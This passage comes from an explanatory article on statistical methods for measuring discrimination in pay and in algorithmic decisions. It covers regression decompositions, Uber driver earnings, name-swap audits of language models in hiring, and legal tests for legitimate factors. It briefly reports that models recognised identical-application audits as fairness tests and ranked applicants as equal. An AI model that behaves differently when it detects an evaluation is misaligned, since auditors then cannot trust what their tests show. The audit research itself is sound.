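The explained part doesn't have this problem, but experts often divide it up by adding controls one at a time and crediting each with the amount the gap shrinks. The amount credited to each control then depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose women at a firm earn $6,400 less than men on average, and men have four more years of experience and are one job grade higher. In a regression with all the controls, each year of experience raises predicted pay by $600, each grade raises it by $3,000, and $1,000 of the gap remains. Among employees of the same sex, each extra year of experience goes with an average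 increase of a fifth of a grade, and each extra grade goes with an average of two more years of experience.

If the expert adds experience first, the gap falls from $6,400 to $1,600, because this order attributes much of the effect of grade to experience. Adding grade then removes only $600. In the opposite order, grade removes $4,200 and experience $1,200. An employer worried about its promotion record would prefer the first order, which attributes less of the gap to grade.

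The economist Jonah Gelbach published a remedy in 2016 that uses the omitted-variable formula. Each control's share is its coefficient in the full regression multiplied by the difference in that control between the groups. Here experience accounts for $600 × 4 = $2,400 and grade for $3,000 × 1 = $3,000. These add up to the $5,400 that the controls explain, and the order in which the controls are added no longer matters. The shares still depend on which controls are in the full regression.

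### Approvals, rejections and people without counterparts

Decisions with two outcomes need a different calculation. The derivation above relies on a straight line passing through the averages, which the curve in a logistic regression doesn't do. If one applicant has a 99 percent chance of approval and another has a 50 percent chance, their average chance is about 75 percent, but the curve gives 91 percent to an applicant midway between them on the log-odds scale. Plugging a group's average characteristics into a logistic equation therefore usually gives the wrong approval rate.

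The analyst can solve this problem by calculating each person's probability first and averaging afterward. The lender approved 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the white applicants and uses it to predict an approval probability for every Black applicant. If those predictions average 52 percent, then 8 points of the 15-point gap are explained and the other 7 are unexplained. Quintero and colleagues note that many researchers instead fit straight lines to yes-or-no outcomes, which keeps the formulas simple but can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

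Averaging individual predictions works with any model, but it requires white applicants who resemble the Black applicants. If no white applicants have similar income and debt, the prediction is a guess. The more controls an analyst uses, the more often this happens. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees by Anthony Strittmatter and Conny Wunsch, who compared people on the ten variables that best explain men's wages and found that 55 percent of women in the private sector had no comparable man.

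A linear regression hides the problem by extending its line into the empty region. Another common response is trimming, which means dropping the people who have no counterpart. The result then describes only those who remain, and anyone who presents it as the whole group's gap in effect assumes that the dropped people face no unexplained gap. This is a bad assumption if the employer put women in jobs that no men hold. The Swiss results changed with the trimming rule, so an expert should report how many people the rule removed and what jobs they held.

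### Machine-learning estimates of pay gaps

Pay may depend on combinations of factors that no analyst would think to put in an equation, and machine learning can search for them. But a learned model's errors may differ between men and women. Double machine learning is a way to keep all or nearly all of this error out of the estimated gap.

The analyst trains two models on one part of the data. The first predicts what a man with a given work record would earn. The second predicts the probability, e, that a person with that record is a woman. On the rest of the data, the analyst then calculates:

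unexplained gap = average of (pay − predicted men's pay) among women − weighted average of (pay − predicted men's pay) among men

Each man's weight is proportional to e / (1 − e), so men whose records resemble the women's count most. If the first model overestimates the pay of men with such records by $500, it will probably overestimate the women's pay by about $500 too, and the subtraction cancels the error. The two parts of the data then swap roles, so no model makes predictions about people it was trained on.

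Flachaire and Picard find that this correction has to match the reference group. Separate pay models for men and women are right when the reference is either group's equation or a fixed mix of the two, but Neumark's reference requires one model fitted to everyone. In 200 simulations, the error from mismatched versions shrank as the sample grew, but the margin of error shrank faster. An auditor with millions of loan decisions could therefore report a slightly wrong gap with a very small margin of error.

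*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) shows more clearly how much the estimates change in practice. Developers train a foundation model on a very large data set and then adapt it to narrower tasks. The paper's model, CAREER, learned to predict people's next jobs from 23.7 million résumés. Vafa, Athey and Blei adapted it to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, using 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019.

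Women in the survey earned 77.5 percent as much as men. A conventional regression raised the ratio to 88.6 percent by controlling for years of experience, schooling, industry, 21 broad occupations and a few other factors. When Vafa and colleagues also used each person's full sequence of jobs, the ratio was between 90.4 and 93.4 percent. The unexplained gap fell from 11.4 percentage points to between 6.6 and 9.6.

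The conventional regression missed some differences that are easy to understand. Managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians, 83 percent of whom are men, earn more than other managers. A control for "manager" groups them with all other managers. They may have different skills, or they may be doing a different job, since the survey has no category for engineering managers.

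Vafa and colleagues show that the simplest way to adapt CAREER, training it to predict wages as accurately as possible, can bring back omitted-variable bias. The model compresses a career into a short list of numbers, and it may lose a detail that barely improves its wage predictions but differs sharply between men and women. The researchers tried three training methods designed to keep such details, and all three did better than ordinary training in simulations where the true gap was known.

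The final ratio ranges from 90 to 93 percent across these methods, while the reported standard errors are about a tenth of a point. Those errors are calculated with the trained model held fixed, so the range is a better guide to the uncertainty. The estimates also leave out anyone whose sex the model predicted from job history with more than 99 percent probability.

A longer job history also reflects more of past employers' decisions. If companies turned women away from engineering jobs twenty years ago, those women's lower pay today counts as explained by their job history. That may be fair when judging a new employer who had no part in those decisions, but not when judging one that made the original assignments. Vafa, Blei and Athey warn in their slides for a related talk, *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, that decompositions are descriptive and are not meant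 to measure discrimination.

### Uber's pay formula

Uber's drivers offer a rare chance to see what a decomposition can explain when everyone knows the pay rule. Software calculated each fare from the trip's time and distance and raised it by a "surge" multiplier when demand was high. The formula was the same for men and women, and drivers had no manager to set their pay and no salary to negotiate.

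*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the earnings of more than a million drivers in the United States from January 2015 to March 2017. One of the researchers, Jonathan Hall, worked at Uber. Men earned about 7 percent more per hour than women. Three differences in how men and women drove accounted for the entire gap.

Driving speed was the largest factor, explaining half of the gap, or about 3.5 percentage points. Men drove 2.2 percent faster on average, which let them finish trips and start new ones sooner.

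Experience explained a third of the gap, about 2.3 points. Drivers learn where to wait and which trips to decline, and those who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned 14 percent more per hour than those who had completed fewer than 100. Men had more experience on the platform, on average, because they drove more hours each week and were less likely to quit.

Location explained the rest, a little over 1 point. According to Cook and colleagues, men drove in places with higher surge pricing and shorter waits. Where drivers worked depended largely on where they lived and, to a lesser extent, on safety. The researchers also checked whether passenger discrimination against women affected earnings and found no evidence that it did.

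With these three factors held constant, the unexplained gap is approximately zero. This is good evidence against disparate treatment, because the formula did not use sex and women who drove like men earned the same as men. But it does not rule out a disparate impact case, because women earn 7 percent less per hour under the formula. In such a case, the three factors would explain how the formula produces the gap, but the employer would still have to justify paying for them. Uber's drivers themselves might have no claim under Title VII, which protects employees, because Uber classifies them as independent contractors.

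Some explained parts of a gap would be easier to justify than others. An experienced driver completes more trips in an hour, and most people would accept that as a reason for higher earnings. That reason would be less convincing if women had less experience because they quit early after passengers harassed them. Similarly, if a woman avoids a profitable neighborhood at night because she considers it dangerous, a regression that controls for location classifies the money she loses as explained.

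Speed is the hardest case. Passengers like to arrive sooner, but faster driving may cause more accidents. Uber could instead pay drivers for the expected length of a trip plus the expected wait for the next one, so that hurrying would earn nothing extra. Whether this would work as a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much it would narrow the gap and how it would affect waiting times and costs. An analyst could estimate the change in the gap by recalculating past fares under the new formula. Estimating the effects on waiting times and costs would probably take an experiment, because drivers would change how they drive.

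## What happens when the audit controls for everything the model uses

Cook and colleagues learned about Uber's pay gap by looking at factors outside the pay formula, namely how fast, where and how long men and women had driven. If they had controlled instead for the formula's own inputs, which are the time, distance and surge multiplier of each trip, they would have found that men and women earned identical fares. The same would be true of any formula that ignored sex, however much less women earned under it overall. An auditor who controls for everything a scoring model uses can miss unequal outcomes in the same way.

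### Why the gap disappears

Let X stand for all the recorded facts that the model uses about a person, and f for its formula, so that the score is f(X). If group membership is not part of X, everyone with the same X gets the same score:

average score, given X and group = f(X)

Once the inputs X are fixed, the model's output f(X) does not depend on group. The gap between members of two groups who have the same X is therefore f(X) − f(X), which is zero. A regression that includes every input in the correct form makes this comparison, so its group coefficient is zero.

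The raw gap can still be any size, because it is the difference between the two groups' average f(X), and the groups may have very different X. Suppose a lender's score is 500 points plus 10 for each year an applicant has lived at the same address. If white applicants average 12 years and Black applicants 5, the raw gap is 70 points. Controlling for years at the address reduces the gap to zero, even if length of residence has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

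A manager who decides from personnel files also knows which employees are women, even if the files don't mention it, and may treat two employees with equal files differently. An economist who controls for everything in the files therefore can't predict the regression's result, and a remaining gap is evidence about the manager. When software makes the decisions, the result can be predicted from the list of inputs, so running the regression mainly checks whether that list is complete.

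The zero does correctly show that the model treats people with identical records the same. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe a regression with every available control as the standard statistical test for disparate treatment. They consider it unsuitable for disparate impact because the controls can include the practice being challenged, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. They found the same effect in simulated police stops.

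Finding no gap after controlling for everything the model uses does not rule out intentional discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages in minority neighborhoods. An analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighborhood would find no racial gap, even though lenders used neighborhood to discriminate.

A model can also pick up an applicant's sex from other inputs. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a Reuters report that a recruiting tool Amazon later abandoned had penalized résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain." A regression that controlled for every word of the résumé would show a coefficient of zero on sex for this tool, because a man with the same phrase on his résumé would lose the same points.

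### What a gap can mean if one remains

If an auditor runs the full regression anyway and finds that women score five points lower than men with the same inputs, the model may be using sex, either as an input or through separate formulas for men and women. The developer's records should show whether it does.

The audit data may also be missing an input. The vendor may have supplied 399 of the 400 inputs, or retrained the model in June without recording which version scored each applicant. The omitted-variable formula from the pay cases still applies. In a pay case, though, a missing factor may be a legitimate reason for the gap. Here the missing input is part of the model the plaintiff is challenging, so the coefficient shows how much that input widens the gap among people who are alike on the other inputs.

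People may also have changed the model's results. A loan officer, for instance, can approve someone who scored below the cut-off. An auditor who has both the original scores and the final decisions can run the regression on each. If the gap appears only in the decisions, the loan officers probably caused it.

The remaining possibility is that the regression has the wrong form. Suppose a model has a single input, x, and the score is x squared. Two groups have these distributions:

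| x | Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 10% |

The average x is 1 in both groups. Group A's average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, and group B's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2. An auditor who controls for x with a straight line gets:

score = −0.2 + 2x − 0.6 × (member of B)

Because the groups have the same average x, the straight line explains none of the difference in their average scores. The audit therefore reports a gap of 0.6 against group B, even though both groups have the same score in every row of the table. The gap arises because the score depends on x squared, so high values of x raise it more than low values lower it, and group A has more of both. If the auditor adds x squared as a control, the gap falls to zero.

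More data would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. But if the model always gives the same score to the same inputs, a correct regression that includes them all will reproduce every score exactly, so any prediction error is a warning sign. The straight line predicts 1.8 for a member of group A with an x of 1, whose actual score is 1. An error like this means that the equation has the wrong form or lacks an input, and the auditor should find out which before interpreting the group coefficient. Pay studies lack this check because economists expect a payroll regression to predict individual salaries imperfectly.

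An auditor can compare groups at every value of a single input, but when a model uses four hundred, almost nobody will match on all of them. The auditor then has to guess which inputs have nonlinear effects and which combinations of inputs matter. Wrong guesses can have a sizable effect even in an ordinary pay study. In *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021) calculated the unexplained pay gap between Swiss men and women in 180 ways, using the same factors each time. Allowing more flexible relationships between those factors and pay lowered the estimates from regression-based methods by around 5 to 19 percent.

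### When the inputs give away the group

A more flexible equation needs more comparable people, and rich data may contain very few of them. The regression estimates the group coefficient from whatever differences in group membership the controls cannot predict. Its margin of error is proportional to:

1 / √(n × (1 − R²))

Here n is the number of people, and R² again measures how well the controls predict group membership. If R² is 0.99, a regression on 10,000 applicants estimates the gap no more precisely than a regression on 100 applicants whose controls are unrelated to group, provided both fit the scores equally well.

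D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that adding controls makes it less likely that the analyst has left out something relevant, but also brings the controls closer to predicting group membership perfectly. The problem is also severe for methods that let the gap differ from person to person. The variance of the estimate depends on 1/e and 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability that someone with given inputs belongs to the group. The two terms add up to 4 when e is 50 percent and to about 34 when it is 3 percent.

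Detailed work histories predict sex fairly well. When Vafa and colleagues predicted sex from the conventional controls in their pay study, the pseudo-R² (a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) was 0.14. With each person's full job history, it was 0.51. In the Swiss data, Strittmatter and Wunsch found that the share of private-sector women without a comparable man rises from 55 to 89 percent when the comparison uses every recorded factor instead of the ten most important.

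Résumé text can reveal gender and ethnicity even without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. Language models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98 and the intended ethnicity with scores of 0.93 to almost 1 (F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). Languages were the main clue to ethnicity.

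Deleting the language field might not stop a model from identifying a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76 percent of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 percent when the cues were faint.

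The researchers in both studies planted the cues, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. But *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that word choice in German résumés written by language models strongly revealed gender even after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

An exactly correct equation would leave no errors, so it would give a gap of zero even with only a few comparable people. But nobody can write such an equation for a model that reads free text without having the model itself, so the auditor has to use an approximation. The approximation can go wrong wherever one group has no counterparts in the other, as in the pay studies. Strittmatter and Wunsch found that comparing only people with counterparts, together with using more flexible methods, reduced the unexplained pay gap by as much as half.

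### Running the model again with changed inputs

An auditor with access to the model does not need to find comparable people. The auditor can submit an application, then resubmit it with only the name changed, from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans. If the score changes by more than it does between identical submissions, the model is responding to the name.

Economists have long done this with human employers by mailing fictitious résumés. In the best-known recent experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with language models in place of the employers. It used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level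 jobs and, for each, four pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except for their names. Each of 14 models answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen.

That gave 24,024 pairs per model. The statistical test uses only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, because the rest don't affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models released later, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

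Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models favored women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that developers' later training reversed the earlier bias. The evidence for a change over time is weak because it includes only one model from 2023, but the newer models' preferences are well supported. A preference for either group can be disparate treatment, although a plaintiff would still have to show that the employer intended it.

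Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less disparity. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 basic profiles in each area with 40 names signaling race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at once. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

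The two audits' findings are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, which could hide a preference in one of them. The models' ratings also slightly favored Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. Neither audit tested a hiring product with an employer's own instructions and applicants, and a different prompt might produce a different gap.

The way an auditor presents applications can affect a model's rankings more than the applicants' names do. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterward in an open-ended question what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. But they also ranked the applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties aren't evidence of a concealed racial preference. The researchers therefore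 mixed the names among applications of varying quality, and the models' open-ended answers then gave that explanation only 2 percent of the time. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers found for race.

Auditors can create a gap by forcing a model to choose between equally qualified applicants. Chen and Xiao gave models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications. When the models had to pick a winner, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. Comparisons with résumés suggesting an Anglo background produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would be far below the four-fifths threshold if read as an impact ratio. The disparity disappeared when the researchers allowed ties. An audit should therefore let the model rate two applicants as equal and present each pair in both orders.

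### Why these tests miss disparate impact

A changed-input test would not have detected the racial disparity caused by Duke Power's diploma rule. If an auditor had changed the race on an application but not the education, the rule would have given the same answer both times. The rule excluded Black workers at a higher rate because a smaller share of them had diplomas, and the test removes that difference by giving both versions of the applicant the same education.

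Vecchione and colleagues point out that disparate impact depends on how the inputs actually differ between groups. The invented lender from earlier could pass every name test and still have an impact ratio of 0.75. Changing more than the name doesn't fully solve this. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found that correcting decisions that depended on protected traits or their close proxies raised the impact ratio but did not equalize selection rates, because the remaining inputs still differed between groups.

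To measure the impact, the auditor has to run the model on the people who apply, or on others whose inputs have the same distribution. The same model can produce a small gap among applicants for nursing jobs and a large one among applicants for warehouse jobs. Vecchione and colleagues criticize an audit of the hiring company HireVue's assessment software on these grounds. The auditing firm reported finding no bias but gave no details about its data, so readers could not tell which applicants the finding applied to.

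## Deciding which factors count as legitimate

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 80 percent of the applicants who have never taken a career break and 20 percent of those who have. Ten percent of the male applicants have taken a break, compared with 40 percent of the female applicants. The tool therefore recommends 74 percent of the men (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) and 56 percent of the women (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20).

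An auditor who ignores career breaks will report a gap of 18 percentage points, while one who controls for them will report no gap, because a man and a woman with the same history have the same chance. Both auditors have the same data and did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about whether an employer is entitled to hold a career break against someone, and they can't settle that with statistics.

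### Tainted variables in court

Employment lawyers have argued about similar choices for decades, usually over job rank and performance ratings. Full professors earn more than assistant professors, so an economist studying faculty pay has good reason to control for rank. But if the university promotes women more slowly because they are women, rank is a tainted variable, and controlling for it hides part of the discrimination.

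Suppose male full professors at a college earn $100,000 and other male faculty earn $80,000, while women earn $1,000 less than men of the same rank. Sixty percent of the men are full professors, but only 40 percent of the women. The average pay gap is $5,000, and controlling for rank reduces it to $1,000. If the college promotes people fairly, $1,000 is the right figure. If bias caused the whole difference in rank, the right figure is $5,000. If bias caused half of it, the right figure is $3,000, which a regression doesn't give with or without the control for rank.

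A guide from CAUT, the Canadian Association of University Teachers, describes a dispute over whether to include rank in pay regressions. Some economists leave it out because including it can hide part of the effect of gender on pay. Others object that without rank, a regression can attribute pay differences to gender when they have another cause.

The leading decision for employers is the Second Circuit's *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989). The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Gray, controlled for seven factors, including teaching experience, doctorates and publications, and found that women earned between $1,036 and $2,277 less than predicted each year of the period at issue. She left out rank, conceding that it might influence salaries but arguing that New Paltz discriminated in assigning it.

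The trial judge was not persuaded, because the plaintiffs' studies of rank left out important factors in promotion and did not show that the differences were statistically significant, while the university had strong evidence that it assigned rank fairly. The judge therefore treated rank as legitimate and relied mainly on the plaintiffs' regressions that included it. Those also showed that women earned less, but the evidence was weaker. The university won, and the Second Circuit affirmed.

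The law is less clear about which side must prove the taint. The Second Circuit cited its earlier decision in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, which allowed rank as a control if it was "clearly not tainted by discrimination." That wording seems to favor plaintiffs when the evidence is uncertain. Yet the women at New Paltz lost on this issue because they had not proved that rank was tainted. The burden of proof matters most when neither side has good data on promotions.

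In *James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings* (1977), by contrast, the Fifth Circuit objected to two of the controls an Alabama manufacturer used to explain a racial gap in earnings: skill level and merit ratings. The court said that the skill measure depended on the job a worker held, and that the ratings came from supervisors who might be biased. If the company had kept Black workers out of skilled jobs, controlling for skill would hide the discrimination they were suing over.

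Performance ratings can decide a case in the same way. Hersch and Bullock cite *Morgan v. United Parcel Service* (2000), in which the employer's expert argued that race was no longer statistically significant once the regression controlled for all performance evaluations. Such a result helps the employer only to the extent that the evaluations can be trusted.

An economist can investigate a suspect control by making it the outcome of another regression. For example, the regression can test whether women reach a given rank as often as men with the same publications and experience. An auditor can do the same with ratings that an employer feeds into a model. Inputs from a credit bureau or a previous employer are much harder to test this way, because the auditor rarely has the underlying records.

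The tainted-variable cases don't settle the career-break example. The hiring company did not cause the applicants' breaks, so there may be no past discrimination by that company to find. The auditor still needs to know whether a break is a good enough reason to reject someone.

### Included-variable bias

In *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, submitted to the Supreme Court in *Inclusive Communities*, Ayres (2014), an economist and law professor at Yale, argued that the legal claim determines which factors a regression should control for. A test for disparate treatment should control for factors that actually influenced the decision, even unjustified ones, because they may offer an innocent explanation for the gap. A test for disparate impact should control only for factors with a plausible business justification. Controlling for any others distorts the estimated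 gap, an error called included-variable bias.

This resolves part of the disagreement between the two auditors. The relevant gap is zero if the claim is that the tool treats women differently from men with the same history. If the claim is disparate impact and the employer cannot justify penalizing career breaks, the relevant gap is 18 points, and the zero is not a defense.

Ayres illustrated the problem with invented data based on *Griggs*. There are 1,000 applicants, 800 white and 200 Black. The employer makes offers only to people who are qualified and have a high school diploma, although the job doesn't require one. It makes offers to about 80 percent of the white applicants and 63 percent of the Black applicants, a gap of 17 points. Controlling for qualifications reduces the gap to 10.6 points. Adding a control for the diploma reduces it to almost nothing.

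The middle figure measures the unjustified impact. Ayres adds that the drop from 10.6 points to nearly zero helps the plaintiffs, because it shows that the diploma rule produced the remaining gap. The choice between the regressions can't rest on which one predicts offers better. The regression with the diploma explains 95 percent of the variation in offers, compared with 24 percent for the one without it, but it mismeasures disparate impact.

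Ayres and Jonathan Borowsky applied this reasoning to police stops in Los Angeles, where they estimated how much more often officers asked Hispanic people than white people for permission to search. An earlier analysis had controlled for the officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations. Removing these controls raised the estimate from about 4 percent to 16 percent and made it statistically significant, Hutchins reports in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*. An officer's complaint record may help predict a search, but it doesn't justify searching the person stopped.

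Many factors are partly justified. Hutchins describes Ayres's example of car loans made without full documentation of the borrower's finances. Such loans may cost more to arrange, but in the data they were associated with charges more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost. Leaving the factor out would ignore the extra cost, but controlling for it fully would treat the whole charge as justified. Ayres proposed capping the coefficient so that the regression gives the factor no more weight than the lender can justify.

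In the career-break example, a break lowers an applicant's chance of a recommendation by 60 percentage points. Suppose the employer has good evidence for a penalty of at most 15 points. Since breaks are 30 points more common among women, 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points of the resulting 18-point gap would be justified and the other 13.5 would not.

The cap is hard to defend. A lender can get estimates of the cost of missing paperwork from industry experts, but there is no agreed figure for the cost of a career break. A learned model also may not have a fixed coefficient to cap, because the effect of a break can depend on age, occupation and hundreds of other inputs. The method seems most useful for one or two disputed factors whose costs someone has measured independently.

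### The input accountability test

*Algorithmic Accountability* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to screen a model's inputs, based on the premise that accuracy alone does not make an input legitimate. Suppose a job requires people to lift 40 pounds regularly, and an employer tests whether applicants can lift 70 pounds once. The test predicts ability to do the job with 90 percent accuracy, but the people it wrongly rejects are mostly women. A 50-pound test would be 85 percent accurate but would cause no disparity. An employer required to use the most accurate test would keep rejecting women who can do the work.

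Bartlett and colleagues find support in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). The authority required police applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded many women. The Third Circuit rejected the argument that more fitness is always better and held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for the job. In 2002 the court nonetheless accepted the 12-minute limit as a predictor of job success, reasoning that an employer may demand better than a 5 to 20 percent chance of success. Employers would have to meet a lower standard under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion.

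The input accountability test begins with a target that the employer can justify, such as the strength needed to work as a prison guard. For each input, Bartlett and colleagues then fit a regression using past employees:

height = a + c × strength + error

The error is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain. The analyst next checks whether the error is correlated with sex, which amounts to checking whether equally strong men and women differ in height on average. If they do, height favors one sex for reasons unrelated to strength, and the developer must remove height from the model.

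Bartlett and colleagues use an example based on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court rejected height and weight requirements for Alabama prison guards. They imagine six men and six women applying. Four of the men and two of the women are strong enough for the job, but the height rule accepts all six men and no women. Height is not an acceptable factor because the rule wrongly accepts two men and wrongly rejects two women. A perfect strength exam would pass twice as many men as women and still be acceptable, because the difference would come entirely from strength. Muscle mass, an imperfect measure of strength, could also be acceptable if its errors affected men and women equally.

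A career break would probably not count as a legitimate factor. Among past employees who did the job equally well, a larger share of women than men will have taken one, so a break still predicts sex after the analyst accounts for performance.

The test's result depends heavily on the target. Bartlett and colleagues discuss an algorithm, used by the insurer UnitedHealth, that measured how sick patients were by how much their care cost. Past medical spending could easily pass the test if the target is cost, since it predicts future cost, but it would fail if the target is illness, because Black patients have historically cost less than equally sick white patients. Similarly, an employer whose managers gave women unfair ratings could get a biased input past the test by using those ratings as the target.

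Luo's (2023) undergraduate thesis, *Detecting Training Data Biases*, makes three further criticisms. One is that a very large data set can make a trivial correlation statistically significant, so a company with millions of records might fail on nearly every input. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A reasonable remedy is to decide in advance how large a correlation must be to matter.

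Luo also warned that a company could add the square, cube and higher powers of the target to the first regression until almost no error was left to test. This is a minor risk with thousands of employees and a single target, because no curve based on strength can explain why two equally strong people differ in height. A company that declared a dozen targets would have much more room to manipulate the result.

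The third criticism is that the test ignores other inputs, even though an input may be related to sex only through them. Luo proposes controlling for those inputs as well, but this can bring back included-variable bias. Suppose a model uses both career breaks and months without a job in the past ten years. The two contain nearly the same information, so controlling for one removes most of the other's link to sex. Both could then pass the test, even though together they penalize women heavily.

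Removing an input may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues applied the test to credit scoring and reported that the model's pseudo-R² fell from 0.108 to 0.1054. That is encouraging for lenders, but it doesn't show that the gap between groups shrank. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same because the remaining inputs contain the same information as the excluded ones.

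### Judging outcomes instead of inputs

That possibility is central to the objection that Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, raises in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). Fair lending law has traditionally focused on what a lender takes into account. Gillis argues that this approach no longer works for algorithms, and that regulators should instead examine the prices people receive. Gillis supports the argument by simulating algorithmic pricing with detailed mortgage data.

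If the developer of the hiring tool deletes the field for career breaks, the model can still calculate a break from the dates of an applicant's jobs. If the developer also deletes the dates, the model may estimate the break from graduation year and total experience. Each of these factors has an ordinary use in hiring, and checking them one by one can miss what the model learns from them together.

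Gillis and a co-author also warned in an earlier paper that forbidding inputs can increase disparities. Suppose men who took a career break tend to do worse in the job, while women who took one do as well as anyone else. A model given applicants' sex would mark down only the men who took a break. Without that input, the model would mark down everyone who took a break, and if equal numbers of men and women apply, four-fifths of those people are women. An employer cannot solve this by giving the model applicants' sex, because scoring men and women by different rules is disparate treatment.

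Gillis proposes that agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau measure disparities in the prices that algorithms set, for both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims. Measuring outcomes shows the combined effect of an algorithm's inputs, but the main objection is that a fair comparison still requires a list of legitimate factors. If Black borrowers pay half a percentage point more on average, a regulator must decide which differences in income, debt or credit history can justify the higher price.

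A regulator could at least publish a single list of legitimate controls for all lenders, which would stop each company from choosing the controls that suit it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is unlikely to do this soon because it removed the effects test from its credit rule in 2026, but a state could.

Gillis argues persuasively against the idea that a model is fair once every input has passed a test. The input accountability test can still help find an input worth investigating. The developer should then retrain the model without that input and compare the two versions on the same applicants. If the gap in outcomes hardly changes, other inputs are probably substituting for the one removed.

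### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that European discrimination law depends too much on context for a developer to turn it into a fixed rule. Judges decide which people to compare, how large a disparity matters and whether the reason for it is acceptable. The researchers therefore proposed giving judges a standard statistic called conditional demographic disparity.

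The calculation compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. If 100 men and 100 women apply, the career-break tool recommends 74 men and 56 women and rejects 26 men and 44 women. Women are 63 percent of those rejected and 43 percent of those recommended, a disparity of 20 percentage points.

The analyst then repeats the comparison among people who are alike on a chosen factor. Among applicants without a career break, women are 40 percent of both those rejected and those recommended. Among applicants with a break, they are 80 percent of both. The disparity is zero in each category, so the average weighted by the number of people in each is also zero. The analyst gets the same two results as the auditors, depending on whether the applicants are divided by career break.

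Wachter and colleagues wanted to leave the choice of factors to courts, so they would not regard this as a failure. The procedure is simple and, unlike a basic regression, doesn't assume that a factor affects everyone in the same way. But it needs enough people in each category, and ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 categories, many of them nearly empty. The average can also hide opposite disparities, such as women doing worse in engineering jobs and better in sales, so an auditor should publish the result for each category.

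Comparing shares can also make a small difference look large. If a tool rejects 1 percent of men and 3 percent of women, and equal numbers apply, women are 75 percent of those rejected but about half of those accepted. That disparity is more than 25 percentage points, but the rejection rates differ by only 2, so a court should see the rates as well.

### Declaring which factors are allowable

In an ordinary regression, the analyst must either include a factor, which can excuse part of the gap, or leave it out, which can distort the results. Causal decomposition analysis gives the analyst another option. It estimates how much a disparity would shrink if one step in a process treated the groups equally. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends a version in which the analyst must declare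 which factors are allowable, meaning fair reasons for a difference.

Their example is a racial disparity in uncontrolled high blood pressure. They want to know how much of it would disappear if doctors were equally willing to start or increase medication. The analyst sorts the other factors into three lists:

- Age and sex are allowable reasons for patients to have different outcomes.
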